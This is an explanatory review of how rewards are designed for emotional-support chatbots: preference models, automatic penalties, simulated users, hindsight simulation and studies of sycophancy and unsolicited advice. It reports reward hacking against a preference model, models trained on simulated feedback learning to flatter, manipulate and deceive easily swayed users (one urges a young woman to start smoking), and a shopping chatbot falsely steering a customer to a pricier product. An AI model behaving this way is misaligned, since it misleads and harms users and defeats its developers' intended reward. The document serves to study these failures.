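Every five training steps, the second model reads 32 replies from the previous step, two for each of 16 messages, along with their preference scores. It looks for faults in the replies that scored above average for their message, because training is about to make those replies more common. It writes a short description of each fault. A fault has to appear in replies to at least two messages, and a further check discards any description that overlaps with an existing penalty. At most one new penalty is added each time.

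A third, smaller model reads every reply in training and marks which active penalties apply. Dynalize retires a penalty if no sampled reply triggers it at a given step. All this runs alongside training, which does not have to pause for new penalties.

The second model can detect overuse, which people comparing single replies can't see. A rater has no reason to mark down a reply for opening with "Okay", but when the researchers trained on the preference model alone, the share of replies that opened this way grew from almost none to about 60%. Advice could spread the same way, since a rater may welcome one suggestion without wanting one in every reply.

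The example about the manager shows what such a penalty could do. Suppose the list contains a penalty for recommending an action:

| Reply | Approval | Reward after penalty | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathy alone | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.325 |
| Sympathy, then advice | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.125 |
| Advice alone | 0.5 | 0 | −0.275 |
| "I see. Let me know if you need anything." | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.175 |

Sympathy alone now ranks first. The empty reply, which tied with sympathetic advice under the feature reward, now falls well behind it. Sympathetic advice still has a positive advantage, so training would at first encourage it a little, but that advantage would turn negative as sympathy alone became more common and raised the group's mean towards 0.6.

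### Results in counselling

The researchers tested Dynalize by training a model to write a counsellor's next reply in a conversation. They fitted the preference model to about 30,000 examples based on clinical psychologists' judgments. To see whether the counsellor model had improved, they used MindEval, a benchmark in which one language model plays a patient and another rates the whole conversation from 1 to 6 on five criteria.

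| Training | Best MindEval score | Mean MindEval score, steps 150–200 | Mean preference score, steps 150–200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference model alone | 3.69 | 3.39 | 1.00 |
| Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.84 | 0.92 |

When training used only the preference model, the preference score kept rising while the MindEval score peaked and then fell, which the researchers interpret as reward hacking. Dynalize ended with a lower preference score and a higher MindEval score. The preferences came from psychologists, so untrained raters did not cause the problem.

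About half of the final gap comes from one criterion, whether replies sound natural and avoid repeated phrases and templates. Dynalize scored 3.66 on it, and the preference model alone scored 2.52. The gaps on the other four criteria, which include clinical competence and the relationship with the patient, were between 0.19 and 0.35. So Dynalize mostly made the counsellor less formulaic, with smaller gains in what a clinician would probably care about most.

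The researchers also tried to repair the preference model. They added about 15,000 pairs in which the preferred reply triggered no penalties and the rejected one triggered at least one, then trained a new policy. The MindEval score again rose and then fell while the preference score climbed, and most of the faults Dynalize found were new. This supports correcting the reward during training, because the policy can find weaknesses that nobody anticipated when collecting the comparisons.

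Outsiders will struggle to check these results because the 10,000 training conversations are private and the preference model is proprietary. Three of the five authors helped to write MindEval. The same language model, GLM 5.2, wrote the penalties, played the patients and graded the conversations. When two other models graded the same conversations, they also scored Dynalize higher, by 0.46 and 0.64 points, so the choice of grader doesn't explain the gap. But no human rated the trained models' replies, and a patient played by a language model may not respond to a counsellor as a real patient would.

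### Penalties that concern advice

Across three counselling experiments, Dynalize accumulated 48 penalties, none of which forbids recommending an action as such. In the main experiment, 7 of the 20 penalties concern how the counsellor presents an exercise or technique. Four cover long explanations of why it works, two cover needless reassurance, for example that the exercise won't be a burden, and one covers long lists of detailed instructions. According to one description, the explanation "delays the actual call to action", which implies that the suggestion is the useful part of the reply.

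In the second experiment, the policy held several turns of conversation with a simulated patient. This experiment produced the penalty "Stacking multiple suggestions as options", which applies when a reply offers a list of activities to someone who "asked for something simple". The penalty therefore targets giving too much advice to someone who asked for it. A related penalty covers numbered, step-by-step plans that feel like homework.

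The penalty closest to one for unwanted advice, "overly directive action prescription", comes from the experiment with the repaired preference model. It applies when a reply "removes member agency" by dictating when, where and how to use a technique instead of exploring this with the patient. A counsellor could still avoid the penalty by suggesting the same technique more loosely.

The researchers report no frequencies for "Stacking multiple suggestions as options". For the main experiment, they compare the two policies on all 20 penalties together. At the end of training on the preference model alone, over 90% of replies to new conversations triggered at least one penalty, and the average reply triggered more than four, compared with fewer than two for Dynalize. Four of the seven penalties on presenting techniques covered rare faults, which disappeared within a few steps after the researchers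 introduced the penalty. They added the penalty for lists of instructions at step 187 of 200, so it had little time to affect the policy.

One of the paper's four sample conversations shows less advice. A patient who had been trying to pause before reacting in irritation said the feeling "kinda took over". The policy trained on the preference model alone replied with a long summary and three techniques to try that morning, while the Dynalize policy asked what that had looked like in the moment. The researchers chose the samples, so this shows only that such a change is possible.

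The lack of a direct penalty for advice may be due more to the method's instructions than to the replies. The researchers told the second model to look for faults that make a reply worse, such as excessive length, stacked questions and formulaic openings, and not to penalize genuine strengths. If the model treats advice as a strength, it will never write a penalty against it, however common advice becomes. A developer could add one by hand, but would then be relying on a written rule as well as on what the method finds.

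### Rewarding a simulated user's emotions

Approval can also come from a model that plays the user. *RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system at Tencent. Each simulated user has a personality, a background, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention. After every reply, the simulator reasons about how the user would feel and updates an emotion score between 0 and 100. The conversation lasts up to ten turns, and the reward is the final score divided by 100.

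Wang and colleagues call this reward verifiable because the simulator derives each change in emotion through set reasoning steps, based on the user's profile and the conversation so far. A developer can also read the simulated user's "inner thoughts", which an ordinary preference model does not provide. But repeating the calculation only confirms that the simulator is consistent. A program that checks a sum compares the answer with a fact that doesn't depend on the program, and no such fact exists for an invented user's feelings. The emotion score is a judgment of the whole conversation, not a check for a stated property of a reply, so it is still an approval reward.

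The simulator's preferences also depend on what the developer writes. In *RLVER*, they come partly from the profiles. *EIBench* (2026), a benchmark whose simulated users have scores for anger and trust, instructs the simulator not to "accept apologies or solutions too quickly". A developer could just as easily write a user who is grateful for every suggestion.

Wang and colleagues raised a small open model's score from 13.3 to 79.2 out of 100, using an older algorithm than GRPO and a prompt to think before replying. Because the same kind of user simulator supplied both the training reward and the test score, the result shows that the model learned to please simulated users, but it doesn't show that people would agree.

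*RLVER* also contains some of the few measurements of advice during training on approval. A language model labelled the strategies in each reply, including advice specific to the user's situation. In the best-scoring version, "deep empathy" rose from 0.8 to 6.53, while advice stayed below 1.1 in every version. The paper calls these figures shares of turns, but they exceed 1, so they are probably counts per conversation. Early in training, the simulated user's emotion score fell by about 4 points on average after a reply with advice. By the end of training, it rose after such replies in the best-scoring version. Wang and colleagues conclude that the policy learned when and how to give advice, but a reply could contain several strategies, so the improvement may have come from the sympathy around the advice.

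An approval reward does not always increase advice, which supports keeping human approval in the reward. The effect depends on the users and on the details of training. The version trained without the prompt to think improved most at crafting solutions. When the researchers made the simulated users more reserved and harder to please, the version trained with that prompt became worse at crafting solutions. The researchers suggest this was because most conversations never reached a point where a suggestion was appropriate.

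*Can You Break RLVER?* (S K, Devarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested the trained models on less cooperative users, who manipulated the model, escalated the conflict or demanded unconditional validation. Across 480 conversations, the best *RLVER* model scored 0.963, against 0.761 for an untrained model of the same size, and it identified users' hidden intentions 47% more often. But the two models did not differ significantly on a separate measure of how well they tracked the user's emotional state.

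The policy became better at improving a simulated user's mood without becoming measurably better at following it. S K and colleagues confine this conclusion to their family of simulators and do not treat it as evidence about what the model understands. If it holds more widely, a policy that pleases most users with warm replies may still fail to detect when one of them wants help.

### Users who approve of harmful replies

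The main objection to rewarding approval is that people sometimes like replies that harm them. Marcus Williams and colleagues showed in 2025 that training on simulated users' feedback can teach a model to flatter, manipulate and deceive users who are easily swayed. The model learned to single out such users even when they were rare.

*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) extended that work to 11 open models and three settings, in which half the users were easily swayed. The reward was a language model's prediction of how satisfied each user would be. In one setting, a 23-year-old aspiring fashion model asked whether to start smoking to stay thin. The trained chatbot replied that she would "be a fool not to try" if she thought it would give her an edge. When a new parent mentioned smoking as a way to relax but wanted healthier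 options, the chatbot suggested talking to a healthcare provider.

The woman who hoped to become a model asked for advice and wanted the answer she got. An approval reward can therefore reduce unwanted advice while making the remaining advice worse. More capable models did not reliably avoid this problem. When the chatbot acted as a life coach, larger models exploited swayable users less (rank correlation between size and exploitation −0.84), but in the setting that included the question about smoking, larger models exploited them more (+0.81). The models all had at most 14 billion parameters and were mostly two or more years old, so the pattern may not extend to current systems.

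The harm can also spread to users who never wanted flattery. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) point out that 24.6% of *RLVER*'s simulated users privately want to hear that they did nothing wrong. They trained the same small model with such users making up between 0% and 50% of the simulated users, then tested it on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong and the community votes on the answer.

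The original model told 34% of the posters at fault that they were not in the wrong. Training without validation-seeking users left this figure almost unchanged, but each additional 10 percentage points of such users raised it by about 3 or 4 points, depending on the grader. The model could still distinguish posters who were at fault from those who were not as well as before, but it had become more likely to side with either group. The figure rose nearly as much for posters at fault who asked to be told if they were wrong (11 points) as for those who made no request (13 points).

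Zhang and colleagues attribute this to opening messages that revealed little about what each user wanted, which led the policy to learn a single standard that suited the mix of users. When they stated each user's goal during training, the policy sided with nearly all the users who wanted validation, whether or not they were at fault, and became more critical of the others.

The same could happen with advice. If many simulated users privately resent suggestions but their messages don't show it, the policy may withhold advice from everyone, including people who ask for it. If the users who welcome suggestions raise the reward more, it may advise everyone. No experiment has tested this, but the mix of simulated users would help determine the reward, just as written rules do.

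Defenders of approval can reply that these experiments based the reward entirely on the user's immediate satisfaction, which a developer need not do. Psychologists can judge the replies in place of the user, as at Sword Health, and penalties can target known faults. Even in the experiments by Eshuijs and colleagues, safe replies could earn high rewards, and the larger models in the life-coach setting tended to find them. Rules have trouble with the same cases, because "recommends an action" is true both of encouraging someone to start smoking and of suggesting that they see a healthcare provider. A penalty on that feature would discourage both replies.

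The reply is a good argument against using approval alone, but it depends on the corrections working. Zhang and colleagues tried penalising the model for siding with users whose goal was to reflect on their own conduct. The model then endorsed posters who were at fault less often in some training runs and more often in others, though the runs differed only in their random starting point. Replacing the emotion score with a general rating of the conversation, from a grader that wasn't told the user's goal, reduced the effect but didn't remove it.

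A developer may also not notice that a correction is needed. Zhang and colleagues found a change that standard tests of flattery and emotional intelligence barely detected. It appeared only when they separated posters who were at fault from the rest and added requests for honesty. To detect a similar change in advice, a developer would have to compare, before and after training, replies to people who asked for advice with replies to people who were only venting.

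## The case for rewarding later benefit

Suppose the model tells the user whose manager took credit for the report, "Next time, send the report to the whole team yourself." The user might find this irritating, try it a month later and get credit for their work. Or they might like the advice, follow it and start a feud with the manager. A check for recommendations would give both cases the same score, and an immediate rating would be higher in the case that ended badly. Supporters of rewarding later benefit conclude that the reward should estimate what happens to the user afterwards.

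Wang, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Feeling Better*, examined 60 papers on building chatbots for emotional conversations and found that 95% aimed at relief. They argue that such chatbots should also sustain people's ability to cope, make their own decisions and stay connected to others. By that standard of benefit, even advice that works could do some harm if users who always receive a ready-made plan get less practice at making their own.

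### A trial of personal advice from GPT-4o

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a large randomised trial of what happens after people receive a chatbot's advice. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, led the trial, which recruited 2,302 people broadly representative of UK adults. Each chose health, careers or relationships as a topic. Most then discussed a personal problem with GPT-4o for 20 minutes, in eight randomly assigned groups that differed in whether the model's instructions stressed safety, asked for concrete actions or included personal details. A ninth group talked to GPT-4o about hobbies or interests instead, as a comparison.

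About 95% of participants returned two to three weeks later. Of those who had discussed a personal problem, 75.6% reported following the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% in the hobby group. GPT-4o also gave the hobby group advice, about 0.4 pieces per exchange, although its only instruction was to stay on the topic.

The researchers combined questionnaires on mood, anxiety, sleep, work and social life into a single well-being score. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored slightly lower than the hobby group (−0.09, 95% interval −0.15 to −0.03). By the follow-up, the two groups no longer clearly differed (−0.02, 95% interval −0.07 to 0.04). People who followed the advice improved more than those who didn't, but this was equally true of advice about hobbies. People who act on suggestions may be more likely to improve, or to report improving, whatever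 the advice is about.

The trial doesn't show whether unrequested advice helps or harms people. The researchers set up the conversations for advice, and no group discussed a personal problem without receiving any, so the lower scores straight after the conversation could have come from dwelling on a problem rather than from the advice. Comparing the eight advice groups doesn't answer the question either, because they received similar amounts of advice. Asking for concrete actions raised the share of messages containing advice by an estimated 0.02, compared with a gap of 0.52 between the advice groups and the hobby group. The trial also covered only one conversation per person with a model that is now old, and a filter replaced any advice it flagged as harmful.

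The results also count against the simplest measure of later benefit, whether the user acted on the advice. Most people followed the advice but benefited no more than people who had chatted about hobbies. In an exploratory analysis, people were more likely to follow the advice when the chatbot had flattered them more. A model rewarded when users follow its advice might therefore learn to flatter them, and it would get no reward for correctly giving no advice.

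### Predicting how a conversation will end

A developer couldn't use follow-up results directly in GRPO, which compares several replies to the same message. A real user receives only one of those replies, so the developer would have to simulate or predict the results of the others.

Yang, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Towards Open-Ended Emotional Support Conversations in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning*, do both. They take a conversation in which someone is seeking support, have a model write several possible next replies, and simulate the rest of the conversation after each one. One language model plays the user, and another acts as a critic, judging after each exchange whether the user's problem has been resolved. The simulation stops when the critic's rating passes a threshold or the conversation reaches a maximum length. The original reply then receives a score:

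score = (critic's final rating + 1 ÷ number of turns) ÷ 2

If the critic's final rating is 1, a reply that leads to this result in two turns scores 0.75, and one that takes five turns scores 0.6. The researchers convert each score into a yes-or-no label and train a small classifier to predict the label from the conversation and the reply. During GRPO, the reward is the classifier's prediction plus a bonus for putting the reasoning and reply in the required format. The researchers run the simulations beforehand, so training doesn't need a new one for every reply.

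To test the method, the researchers had GPT-4o play both the user and the critic. A 7-billion-parameter model resolved the problem in 26.5% of conversations before training and 41.5% after. When they used an untrained classifier for the reward, the figure fell to 18.5%, so the improvement depended on what the classifier had learned. Three annotators with backgrounds in psychology compared replies from 100 conversations and preferred the trained model to one with a standard prompt 92% of the time.

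The annotators judged the replies without seeing how they affected anyone, so their preferences are evidence only of approval. Like the results in *RLVER*, the other results show success only with simulated users. Yang and colleagues call the effect "enduring", but their reward counts effects only up to the end of a simulated conversation. They acknowledge that they did not measure changes in real users' emotions.

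The paper doesn't report how training affected the amount of advice. The bonus for speed could encourage the model to offer solutions early if the simulated user accepts them readily. But in the paper's sample conversation, the trained model responds to someone whose partner has just left by acknowledging the pain and asking whether they want to talk about it, without recommending anything. So predicting later effects doesn't necessarily lead to advice.

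*Interactive Dialogue Agents via Reinforcement Learning on Hindsight Regenerations* (2024) describes an earlier method that relied on people's own reports of distress. Its reward model reads ten conversations, each with the help-seeker's ratings of their negative emotion before and after, and then predicts the final rating for a new conversation. These ratings measure relief at the end of a conversation rather than benefit weeks later.

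### Judging advice after its simulated consequences

Someone who rates advice immediately has to guess how it will turn out, and the chatbot can influence that guess by sounding optimistic. In *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) show the evaluator a simulated outcome before asking for a judgment.

Their main experiments simulate shopping. A customer who needs a television with 8K resolution, for example, consults the chatbots of two shops and decides what to buy. The customer then learns the outcome, such as that the television lacks 8K, and says which shop's service was better. Llama 3.1 70B played the customer and simulated the outcomes. The researchers collected 11,000 of these comparisons for each task and used them in ordinary preference training. In one version, they trained a reward model to predict which conversation the customer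 would prefer in hindsight.

The researchers then tested two chatbots on 200 people, one trained on immediate judgments and the other on judgments in hindsight. Each participant received a shopping requirement, consulted one chatbot, and rated it before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement. The utility score in the table is 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying an unsuitable product. For a suitable product, it is the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid.

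| Training | Rating before outcome (1–5) | Rating after outcome (1–5) | Utility | Regretted decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate judgments | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Judgments in hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The ratings before the outcome were almost identical, so immediate approval didn't reflect a large difference in how well people chose. This is stronger evidence than a simulated test would provide, although the participants were shopping to meet an assigned requirement and didn't have to live with the product.

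The method works partly because the simulated outcome doesn't depend on what the chatbot claims. Falsely telling a customer that a television has 8K resolution may secure the sale, but it doesn't change the specification the simulator uses. The simulator doesn't have to be very accurate. In a separate simulated test, a small chatbot trained on immediate judgments had a utility of −0.71. Training on hindsight judgments raised this to 0.18 when the large simulator produced the outcomes and to 0.12 when the chatbot's own model did.

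Personal advice is harder to simulate because there is no specification. To judge "send the report to the whole team yourself", the simulator would have to generate the manager's reaction. If it tended to produce reasonable managers, advice to confront them would look good. The reward might also miss the annoyance of unwanted advice, since an evaluator who learns that the plan worked could forgive the chatbot for offering it.

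Liang and colleagues also report a case in which hindsight failed. A customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks, and two models had them, at $950 and $770. The chatbot trained with hindsight claimed that only the $950 model was suitable, and the customer bought it. Learning that the racks were adjustable would not have exposed the false claim, because the customer never found out about the cheaper model. Similarly, a user who follows mediocre advice and gets an acceptable result may never learn that a different suggestion, or being heard, would have helped more. The researchers also tested a version that revealed full information about the options, but nobody can provide such information for a conflict at work.

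### The proposal for a well-being mode

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose that AI companies offer at least one widely accessible mode trained for users' long-term well-being. They accept immediate approval as a reasonable target for tasks such as coding and summarising, but object to it for relationships, hard decisions and personal goals, where people may prefer replies that don't serve them well.

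One example from Anderson and colleagues is a user who keeps asking for reassurance about a romantic interest's ambiguous behaviour. "They're probably just busy" may be a good reply the first time, but repeating it for weeks could delay an honest assessment of the relationship. Raters who see one reply at a time would never penalise the repetition. Anderson and colleagues therefore want developers to compare whole conversations by later results, such as users' regret or clarity, and to ask willing users about those results days or weeks afterwards.

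The paper cites the UK trial as evidence that current chatbots' advice isn't improving people's lives. The trial is consistent with that claim, but it didn't compare training methods, so it doesn't show that approval training was the cause or that training on outcomes would do better. The paper also doesn't include an experiment testing its proposal.

In contrast to the concern about over-advising, they list the tendency to "avoid unsolicited advice" among the ways assistants defer too much to users. They also want a chatbot to be able to challenge a user when it matters. Rewarding later benefit could therefore increase unrequested advice if such advice turned out to help.

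The obvious objection is that this is paternalistic, since a developer would be deciding what is good for people who might disagree. Anderson and colleagues answer that users should choose the model's mode and be able to override it, and that the model should briefly explain why it is challenging them. Users could choose a "concierge" that carries out requests, a "collaborator" that thinks with them or a "coach" that challenges them. Their choice would also help the grader judge whether advice is welcome. But someone who chose a coach may later want only to vent. *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026), a study of a companion chatbot over time, found that users' goals varied between conversations and could change with continued use.

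### Late and noisy outcomes

People's outcomes depend on far more than a chatbot's reply. In the UK trial, about 6–8% of participants in each group moved from below the clinical threshold to above it by the follow-up, as measured by brief screening questionnaires for depression and anxiety. The rates were similar whether people had discussed problems or hobbies. A reward based on individual outcomes would penalise whatever replies those people happened to receive. Even with over 2,000 people in the trial, the later effect of a whole conversation couldn't be distinguished from zero, so a developer would need far more data to detect the effect of one suggestion.

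Even if the outcome were clear, the developer would still have to work out which reply caused it. Anderson and colleagues suggest training a model to predict the eventual outcome from a partial conversation, then using potential-based shaping to spread the reward over the replies. In a simple version, the reward for each reply is the change in the predicted outcome, and a final step adds the difference between the real outcome and the last prediction. If a confident piece of advice raises the prediction from 0.5 to 0.8, that reply receives 0.3. If the real outcome is then 0.4, the final step subtracts 0.4, and the total reward is −0.1, which is the real outcome minus the first prediction.

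The correction prevents a policy from gaining overall by writing replies that merely get high predictions, but it requires real outcomes. Yang and colleagues' method uses the prediction itself as the reward, so a policy could exploit any mistake the classifier makes, just as it could exploit mistakes in a preference reward model. Follow-up data would reduce this risk, but Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that collecting it raises privacy problems and that the answers may be sparse and biased.

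### Using a checkable feature as a stand-in

A developer could instead use outcomes to decide which features to reward, and then train on those features alone. Anderson and colleagues describe a similar approach as the one needing the fewest resources among their options. They would score each reply for behaviour that psychologists link to well-being, such as keeping emotional support separate from endorsement of the user's views. Before using the scores, they would check that they predict outcomes that matter.

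One such feature could be "recommends no action after a complaint", and a grader from the UK trial could help measure it. Luettgau and colleagues had GPT-4o label each chatbot message as advice or not, counting soft suggestions such as "You might want to try meditation", and calculated the share of messages that were advice. Participants were more likely to follow the advice when this share was higher. But the researchers caution that this link may not be causal, because participants influenced how much advice they received, and following advice isn't the same as benefiting from it.

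To justify using the feature as a stand-in for later benefit, researchers would first have to show that changing the feature changes that benefit. They could ask participants to describe a personal problem, randomly assign half to a chatbot that gives advice only on request, and follow both groups for several weeks. The two chatbots would need to be equally warm and write replies of similar length, or differences in warmth or length could explain the result.

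The researchers would also have to report results separately for people who wanted advice and people who didn't. Suppose withholding advice raises later well-being by 0.2 points for the 60% of users who only want to vent and lowers it by 0.3 points for the other 40%. The average effect is zero, even though withholding advice affects both groups. A developer who saw only the average would discard a useful feature, and one who studied only people who were venting might apply it to users it harms. Researchers could separate the groups in a trial by asking people beforehand what they want, but a deployed chatbot would still have to work out which group each user is in.

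A successful trial would support rewarding the feature only for the kind of replies that participants received. Training could produce a model that recommends nothing by giving cold or empty replies, which might not help anyone. The developer would therefore need to repeat the follow-up with the trained model, and again after later rounds of training.

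## How feature scores and human ratings have been compared

Rewarding a checkable feature instead of human approval matters only if the two favour different replies. If people dislike advice they didn't ask for, training on their ratings will discourage it without a separate rule. If they like it, a rule against it will train the model to give replies that raters like less, and the developer will need another reason for the rule, such as evidence that users benefit later. Researchers have compared feature scores with human ratings for several properties of replies, but mostly for how much a reply agrees with the user.

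### What a fair comparison requires

A test of unsolicited advice needs users who asked for advice and users who didn't, and both groups need some replies that give advice and some that don't. In an invented example, one user asks, "How do I get my name back on the report?" and another only complains about a manager. Raters score the replies from 0 to 4.

| User's message | Reply without advice | Reply with advice | Effect of advice |
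|---|---|---|---|
| Asks how to get credit | 1.5 | 3.2 | +1.7 |
| Only complains | 2.6 | 2.9 | +0.3 |

With these ratings, a penalty for advising people who only complain would favour the reply that raters like slightly less. If the advice had scored 2.0 after the complaint, the penalty and the ratings would favour the same reply. The researcher also needs the top row, which shows whether people liked the advice when they had asked for it, because a low score after the complaint might only mean that the advice was poor.

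The replies also need to be about the same length, or raters may be rewarding the extra words. The sympathy-only reply to the complaint about the manager has 15 words and the reply with both sympathy and advice has 16, so the two would make a reasonable pair.

They should also agree with the user to the same extent. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, point out that a chatbot can implicitly affirm a user's account by offering suggestions without questioning the account. For example, a chatbot that advises the user to keep dated drafts implicitly accepts that the manager stole the credit. Raters who liked that advice might be responding to the agreement.

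Researchers must also tell raters what to judge. A rater who asks "Would this person like the reply now?" may choose differently from one who asks "Would this help them over the next few months?"

Finally, the comparison is only informative if whoever marks the features doesn't use the ratings. If a developer adjusts a grader's instructions until its marks for "unwanted advice" match the replies that raters disliked, the marks will agree with the ratings by design and can't show whether people dislike such advice. Testing a policy with the rule that trained it, as in one automated test of OpenAI's Rule Based Rewards, is also circular because the score should rise if training works at all, even if people dislike the new replies.

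In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*, Kumar, Vold and colleagues (2026) trained a model to give personal advice, using a grader's quality ratings as the reward. One rating was for how much harm the advice might do. On a seven-point scale, the training grader and a second grader together rated the new replies 0.36 points less harmful than the original model's, but human raters found them 0.21 points more harmful.

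Adding a second grader exposes only some of the first one's errors. In a separate test, Kumar and colleagues used one grader to pick the best of 64 replies to each message, and the improvement in quality was only 56% as large when measured with a second grader. But both graders' scores wrongly predicted that the trained model's advice would seem less harmful, and only the human ratings revealed this.

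### Whether people notice the feature

Raters can't deliberately penalise something they don't notice. Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, tested whether people notice when a chatbot agrees with an upset user's view of events, which the researchers call endorsement. For example, "They clearly don't respect you" treats the user's guess about someone's motives as fact. Endorsement isn't advice, since it recommends nothing.

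The study used 2,991 posts from Reddit communities for venting and for seeking advice, excluding posts with words such as "vent" or "advice". GPT-5.6 Luna answered each post three times: once without special instructions, once as a close friend and once as a licensed therapist. Two graders, Qwen3.8-Max and Claude Sonnet 5, checked each reply for nine behaviours and rated the strength of any they found from 1 to 4. Both graders successfully scored 8,930 replies.

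The researchers then used factor analysis, which groups behaviours that tend to occur together, and found three groups. Soothing includes validating feelings and calming the user. Reframing includes suggesting another interpretation and gently questioning the user's moral judgment. Endorsement includes agreeing about who is to blame, stating guesses about motives as fact and intensifying the emotion. The correlation between endorsement and soothing was only 0.04, so how soothing a reply is barely predicts whether it endorses the user's account.

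To check the graders, the researchers recruited two raters with clinical training from a university counselling programme, who independently marked 60 replies without knowing the persona or the graders' marks. They also recruited 94 American adults, without requiring clinical training, to mark those 60 replies and 30 others using a simplified version of the checklist. About three of these adults rated each reply, and the majority decided whether a behaviour was present.

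| Behaviour | Agreement between the two experts | Agreement of Qwen / Claude with the experts' average | Lay majority found it when both experts did | Lay majority marked it absent when both experts did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soothing | 0.80 | 0.67 / 0.72 | 86% | 59% |
| Reframing | 0.69 | 0.71 / 0.65 | 67% | 80% |
| Endorsement | 0.40 | 0.63 / 0.65 | 60% | 86% |

The agreement figures are weighted kappas, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The lay majority's main error on endorsement was missing it. They found 18 of the 30 instances that both experts had marked, and they rarely saw endorsement where both experts saw none. Chi and colleagues conclude that graders can help to catch what ordinary users miss in their ratings.

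The evidence for this blind spot is limited. With only 30 instances, the 95% interval for the 60% detection rate runs from 42% to 75%. The experts also disagreed more about endorsement than about the other behaviours, so it may be hard for anyone to judge. The average lay rating of endorsement agreed with the experts' average at 0.41, about as closely as the two experts agreed with each other. Averaging inflates the lay figure by removing some individual error, but the gap between lay people and experts may still be smaller than the detection rate suggests.

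Averaging the experts' ratings also makes the graders look better than they are, and Chi and colleagues warn against concluding that the graders outperformed the experts. The researchers used Qwen's scores to choose replies with a wide range of endorsement, which probably made agreement higher than it would be on a random sample.

These detection rates probably don't apply to advice, because a list of steps is easier to spot than a guess about motives that is stated as fact. Raters who reward unrequested advice may notice it and like it.

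### Whether people reward the feature

The lay raters also scored each reply for helpfulness and desirability. The first three columns of figures below show how much each persona changed the graders' scores across all replies, in standard deviations. The last two show the lay raters' average scores for the pool of 90 replies.

| Persona | Soothing | Reframing | Endorsement | Helpfulness (0–4) | Desirability (0–4) |
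|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instructions | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.73 | 2.77 |
| Friend | +0.35 | −0.08 | +0.21 | 2.87 | 2.93 |
| Therapist | +0.48 | +0.22 | −0.10 | 2.78 | 2.67 |

The friend persona endorsed more and reframed less than the therapist persona, but the raters found the two about equally helpful. The estimated difference was 0.10 points in the friend's favour, with a 90% interval from −0.08 to 0.27. The interval fell within the half-point margin the researchers had set in advance for calling the personas equivalent. The differences in desirability were also too small to be statistically reliable.

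Chi and colleagues infer that favourable ratings can conceal important differences in behaviour. This is true when a developer compares the personas' average ratings. But those averages don't show that raters were indifferent to endorsement, because the personas differed in endorsement by only about 0.31 standard deviations. If raters gave an extra half point for each standard deviation of endorsement, the friend persona would gain only about 0.16 points, which the interval allows. A sharper test would compare ratings of individual replies with and without endorsement.

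Length may also have affected the ratings. When the researchers adjusted the graders' scores for length, the friend's lead in endorsement grew to 0.43 standard deviations, and the therapist's lead in soothing was no longer reliable. This suggests that the therapist's replies were longer, so a preference for longer replies could have cancelled out a preference for endorsement.

Cheng and colleagues used a much stronger contrast and found that people did reward agreement. In their first experiment, 804 participants read about a dispute in which Reddit users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They read an AI reply that either affirmed the poster's actions or sided with the Reddit users, then answered questions as if they were the poster. In the second experiment, 800 participants discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers had modified the chatbot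 either to affirm users or not to.

Participants in both experiments rated the affirming replies about 9% higher in quality. They also trusted the affirming model more and were more willing to use it again. But those who discussed their own conflict with it became more convinced that they were right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and were about half a point less willing to repair the relationship.

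These figures come from the 2025 preprint. *Science* published the study in 2026, with a larger sample. Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* reports that the study had more than 2,400 participants, that they showed the same preference for affirming models, and that they considered affirming and non-affirming models equally objective. This last result fits Chi and colleagues' finding that people often miss endorsement, and it suggests that people can reward agreement without recognising it as a bias.

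The results probably differ because the contrasts differed in size. Cheng and colleagues compared replies that took opposite sides, while the friend and therapist personas differed only slightly in how often and how strongly they endorsed. A personal stake in the conflict could also matter, but it can't fully explain the difference, because participants in the first experiment preferred affirmation even in a stranger's dispute.

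These experiments are the clearest evidence that a feature score and human ratings can favour different replies. A rule against affirming the user would have selected replies that people rated lower but that left them more willing to make amends. It is less certain that those replies were better for people, because participants reported their intentions straight after the conversation and nobody checked later whether they apologised. In the second experiment, no outsider had judged who was at fault, so some participants may have been right not to apologise.

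### Immediate preference and longer-term help

Kumar and colleagues asked raters separately about a reply's immediate appeal and its longer-term help. They were studying "persona collapse", in which a model responds to every personal problem in the same reassuring way. They classify replies by whether each one comforts or challenges the person, and by whether it helps the person see the situation clearly and make their own decisions. For example, a good challenge questions the user's account and offers a way forward, while a cynical one is harsh and offers no way forward.

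All three graders classified replies from GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro as constructive support more often than top-voted human replies to the same 1,280 Reddit situations, but the size of the gap varied. One grader put the models' shares between 91% and nearly 100%, and the human share at 46%. The other two put the models' shares between 55% and 92%, and the human share at about 14%.

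The researchers first tried to fix this by training a small open model, OLMo 3 7B Instruct, to imitate human advice. A grader judged when a reply ought to question the poster's account. The original model questioned it in about 16% of those cases, and the three imitation models did so in 53–56%.

In the first human study, 178 people each read six anonymous replies to each of four situations. The replies came from the original model, the three imitation models and two versions of the original model with special prompts. Participants ranked the replies twice:

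- For Immediate Preference, they predicted which reply the person would most want now, with an emphasis on comfort, validation and emotional relief.
- For Longer-Term Help, they judged which reply would help the person make progress, even if it was less comforting.

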